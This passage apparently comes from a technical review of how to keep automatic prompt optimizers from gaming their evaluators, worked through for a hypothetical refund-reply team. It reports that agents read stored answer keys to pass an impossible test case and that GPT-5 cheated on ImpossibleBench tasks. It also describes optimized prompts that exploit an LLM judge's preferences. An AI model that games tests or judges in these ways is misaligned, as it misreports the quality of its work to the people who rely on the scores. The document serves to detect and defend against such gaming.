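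The final condition uses the same judge and labels as the search, so it rejects edits that lower the score but keeps any that raise it merely by matching what the judge rewards. It also keeps edits that leave the score unchanged, and these can accumulate. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its system edits "skills", documents of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, and keeps an edit only if the score improves on examples that weren't used to write it.

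### Limits on edits and examples

Wahi's mechanical checks allow two instruction edits and one new example per round, or up to five edits when the critic calls for restructuring. The limit on examples is tighter because copying a training case into the prompt is the quickest way to memorize it. The LLM reviewer also rejects stretches of about ten words copied from a training case.

A check for copied text would probably have caught the list of training questions and answers that Lumer and colleagues found in their winning prompt. The first accepted edit added the list, which already made up 39% of one of the agent's two prompts. Limiting the number of edits might not have helped, since one edit can add a page of text.

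Limits on text don't limit behaviour either. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) analyses 59 edits to skill documents and how each changed the amount of input the agent processed. Changes in document length explained only 10% of the variation, while changes in the number of turns the agent took explained 93%.

SkillOpt directly tests a limit on edits. With at most four edits per round, it scored 87.1% on search questions, 77.5% on spreadsheets and 61.3% on maths, compared with 84.6%, 75.7% and 57.3% without a limit. But what appears to be the same four-edit setting scored 56.5% on maths in another of the paper's experiments, and a limit of 16 edits did about as well as a limit of four. The benefit is therefore hard to distinguish from noise. These scores also come from the metric that guided the search, so they can't show whether the limit kept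 the skills closer to what users want. PrefPO-Minimal's slightly lower hacking rate is weak evidence that limiting edits might help with this.

A limit doesn't distinguish memorized details from real rules. Wahi's reviewer checks whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the evaluation set. A rule that sets a 30-day limit passes if it comes from the company's policy, but not if the optimizer inferred it from three rejected replies, even though the sentence in the prompt is the same.

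### Checking that the format survives

Before committing an edit, Wahi's loop tries it on the prompt and confirms that the result still parses and declares the same output format. This should stop edits like the one that asked for a list and crashed the scoring script. It makes sense to run this check first because it takes almost no compute, while one optimization pass on the 100-case suite used about 45 million tokens on evaluation.

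The evidence consists of individual incidents, and this check examines the prompt instead of the outputs. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, optimized prompts made the model reason for so long that it reached the length limit before answering. The team could catch this by running the new prompt on a few emails and confirming that a program can read every reply. The harness should also report unreadable replies instead of giving them a default score. Even then, Wahi notes that passing a format check is little evidence that the content is correct.

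### New inputs and new evaluators

Only Wahi's largest suite had a useful held-out set. Scores there rose by 11.1 points in training (nine of 81 cases) and 10.5 points on held-out cases (two of 19). Each held-out case counted for 5.3 points, and rerunning an unchanged suite could shift the result by one case. The result makes a serious loss on new cases unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the whole gain carried over.

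If a prompt exploits the judge, scoring new inputs with the same judge can't reveal it. To detect the problem, the refund team needs an evaluator that the optimizer never used, preferably applied to new emails.

Lumer and colleagues tried this on a small scale by rescoring 12 held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, after a search that used judges from OpenAI. The gain persisted under the new judge, at 0.129 compared with 0.069 under the original ones, but 12 tasks are too few to establish that it was larger.

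The result of such a check can depend on which judge the team holds back. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes running ProTeGi on legal questions with a lenient judge and a strict one. Prompts optimized for the lenient judge did better under the strict judge than prompts optimized for the strict judge did under the lenient one, and they sometimes beat prompts optimized for the strict judge directly. Optimizing for the strict judge produced narrower prompts that fitted particular cases. The paper compared only two judges, so something other than leniency may explain the difference.

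Replacing the judge but keeping the rubric leaves the rubric's gaps in place. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a training judge with three frontier models that use the same rubrics and prompts. This comparison isolates the training judge's own mistakes, but it can't reveal a requirement that the rubrics leave out.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scoring in reinforcement learning, describes an experiment that trained a model using a judge to score its medical answers against a rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that didn't deserve credit grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, yet judges working without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges may have been biased, and the experiment trained weights instead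 of revising prompts, but the result suggests that a better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. For the refund team, staff who decide whether a reply settles the customer's request would be a more useful second evaluator than another model running the same checks.

### Panels of judges

The team could also use several judges at once, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number is

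$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

They tested panels on 400 pairs of answers with a known better answer:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 judges (five small open-weight models, two prompts each) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
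| 6 frontier models and 5 small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

(Ties count as errors, which lowers the majority score of the first panel.)

The frontier models made fewer errors but shared more of them, even when they came from three different companies. Adding small models made the panel more independent, but it was slightly less accurate than the three best models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same when nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another. On the main dataset, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and when they all agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Across three such datasets, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026)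 also reports that mixing model families under a shared prompt doesn't make their errors independent.

Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less with a consistent bias, because averaging removes only random variation. When Lumer and colleagues scored each output three times during the search, the average gain on new tasks was 0.059, compared with 0.075 when they scored each output once. They ran each version only twice, so the difference means little, but there was no sign that repeated scoring helped.

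None of these panel studies tested whether a panel stops an optimizer from exploiting its judges. Wahi warns that repeated optimization against the same panel can expose blind spots its members share. For example, if every judge thinks a refund reply sounds more authoritative with a clause number, their agreement is no evidence that the customer needed one.

### Keeping metrics apart

To stop small gains from hiding a serious loss, the refund team could keep an edit only if the overall score rises and no essential check gets worse.

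The deep-research agent shows why separate scores are useful. On 200 held-out tasks, its three main citation-quality scores each rose by about 0.09. Its answers also became slightly more accurate overall, with 12 changing from wrong to right and six from right to wrong. Lumer and colleagues explain that the new prompt puts the answer first, which sometimes makes the agent commit to a wrong answer where it previously hedged. A team that considers confident errors the worst outcome would want to count those six separately.

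Requiring each edit to meet separate conditions can also stop the search. Of the 59 skill edits described earlier, the optimizers kept 30. The kept edits raised the amount of input the agent processed by about 10% on average, and the rejected ones by about 14%, so selection did little to limit input. But only five of the 59 preserved the success rate without increasing input, so a rule requiring both would have blocked nearly all the edits.

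Noise makes strict rules harder still to satisfy. Suppose the refund team has 20 checks, and each has a 30% chance of dipping by luck after a harmless edit. If the dips are independent, the chance that none of the checks dips is

$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$$

The team would do better to protect a few essentials, such as correct amounts and no impossible promises, and to allow for small random changes.

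### Cases that no honest system can pass

An impossible test case has a reference answer that honest work can't produce, so passing it is a warning sign. Wahi discovered this method by accident. In one contract case, the answer key treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Agents passed all 47 cases in the suite, including that one, which revealed that they had read stored answers.

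*ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the idea to coding tasks. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54.0% of the time. This is good evidence that such tasks can detect cheating by agents, though the models are now old and the benchmark doesn't involve prompt optimization.

Writing one impossible case per suite takes little effort. For refunds, it could be an ordinary email whose label names a clause that doesn't exist. An agent that passes may have read the answer key, but a coincidence or a bug in the scoring code could also explain the result, so the team should investigate any pass. Wahi advises keeping such cases out of the main quality score. The team should also keep them away from the critic, which might otherwise revise the prompt to fit an absurd label. Failing the case is some evidence that the agent hasn't read the answer key, but it doesn't show whether the prompt exploits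 the judge.

### Human review of the final prompt

A person who reads the final prompt can find copied answers, as Lumer and colleagues did, and can delete any exploit that the text describes. But a reviewer can't easily predict from the text how a prompt will behave. In Wahi's system, an agent without file access timed out on four cases because its prompt told it to read a reference file. Adding an instruction not to use files fixed two of them. Nearly the same instruction fixed all four when Wahi moved it to the top of the section and stated that it took priority.

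The team should therefore review outputs as well as the prompt, including outputs for emails the optimizer never used. It should also limit how many times the optimizer can revise a rejected edit. Wahi's loop stops after three attempts, partly because an optimizer that keeps receiving a reviewer's objections may learn to satisfy the reviewer without improving the prompt.

### Catching a rule to cite a policy in every reply

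Suppose the optimizer adds the sentence "Cite a policy clause in every reply." All 200 of the team's emails have a clause label, so the sentence raises the score. Later, a customer asks only whether her refund has gone through, and the model cites a clause even though none applies.

| Safeguard | Would it catch the rule? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on edits and examples | No | The edit is one sentence with no example |
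| Format check | No | The replies are still ordinary text |
| Rerunning the training emails | No | The pass rate rises |
| Held-out emails with the same script | No | These emails all have a clause label too |
| New evaluator on the old emails | Probably not | A relevant clause exists for every email |
| New evaluator on emails where no clause applies | Probably | The irrelevant citation is visible in the reply |
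| Panel of judges | Uncertain | The judges may share a preference for citations |
| Separate check for irrelevant citations | Yes, if some test emails need no clause | The check measures the fault directly |
| Impossible test case | No | Nobody has read the answer key |
| Human review of the prompt | Possibly | The rule is easy to see but sounds reasonable |

A manager who asked Wahi's question about replacing every case would be more likely to object to the rule, because the rule looks right only when every email has a clause that applies. The team could also collect ten emails that need no clause and have staff read the replies. Unlike an impossible case, this is a test that a good prompt can pass, but a prompt that makes the model cite a clause every time would fail on all ten emails.
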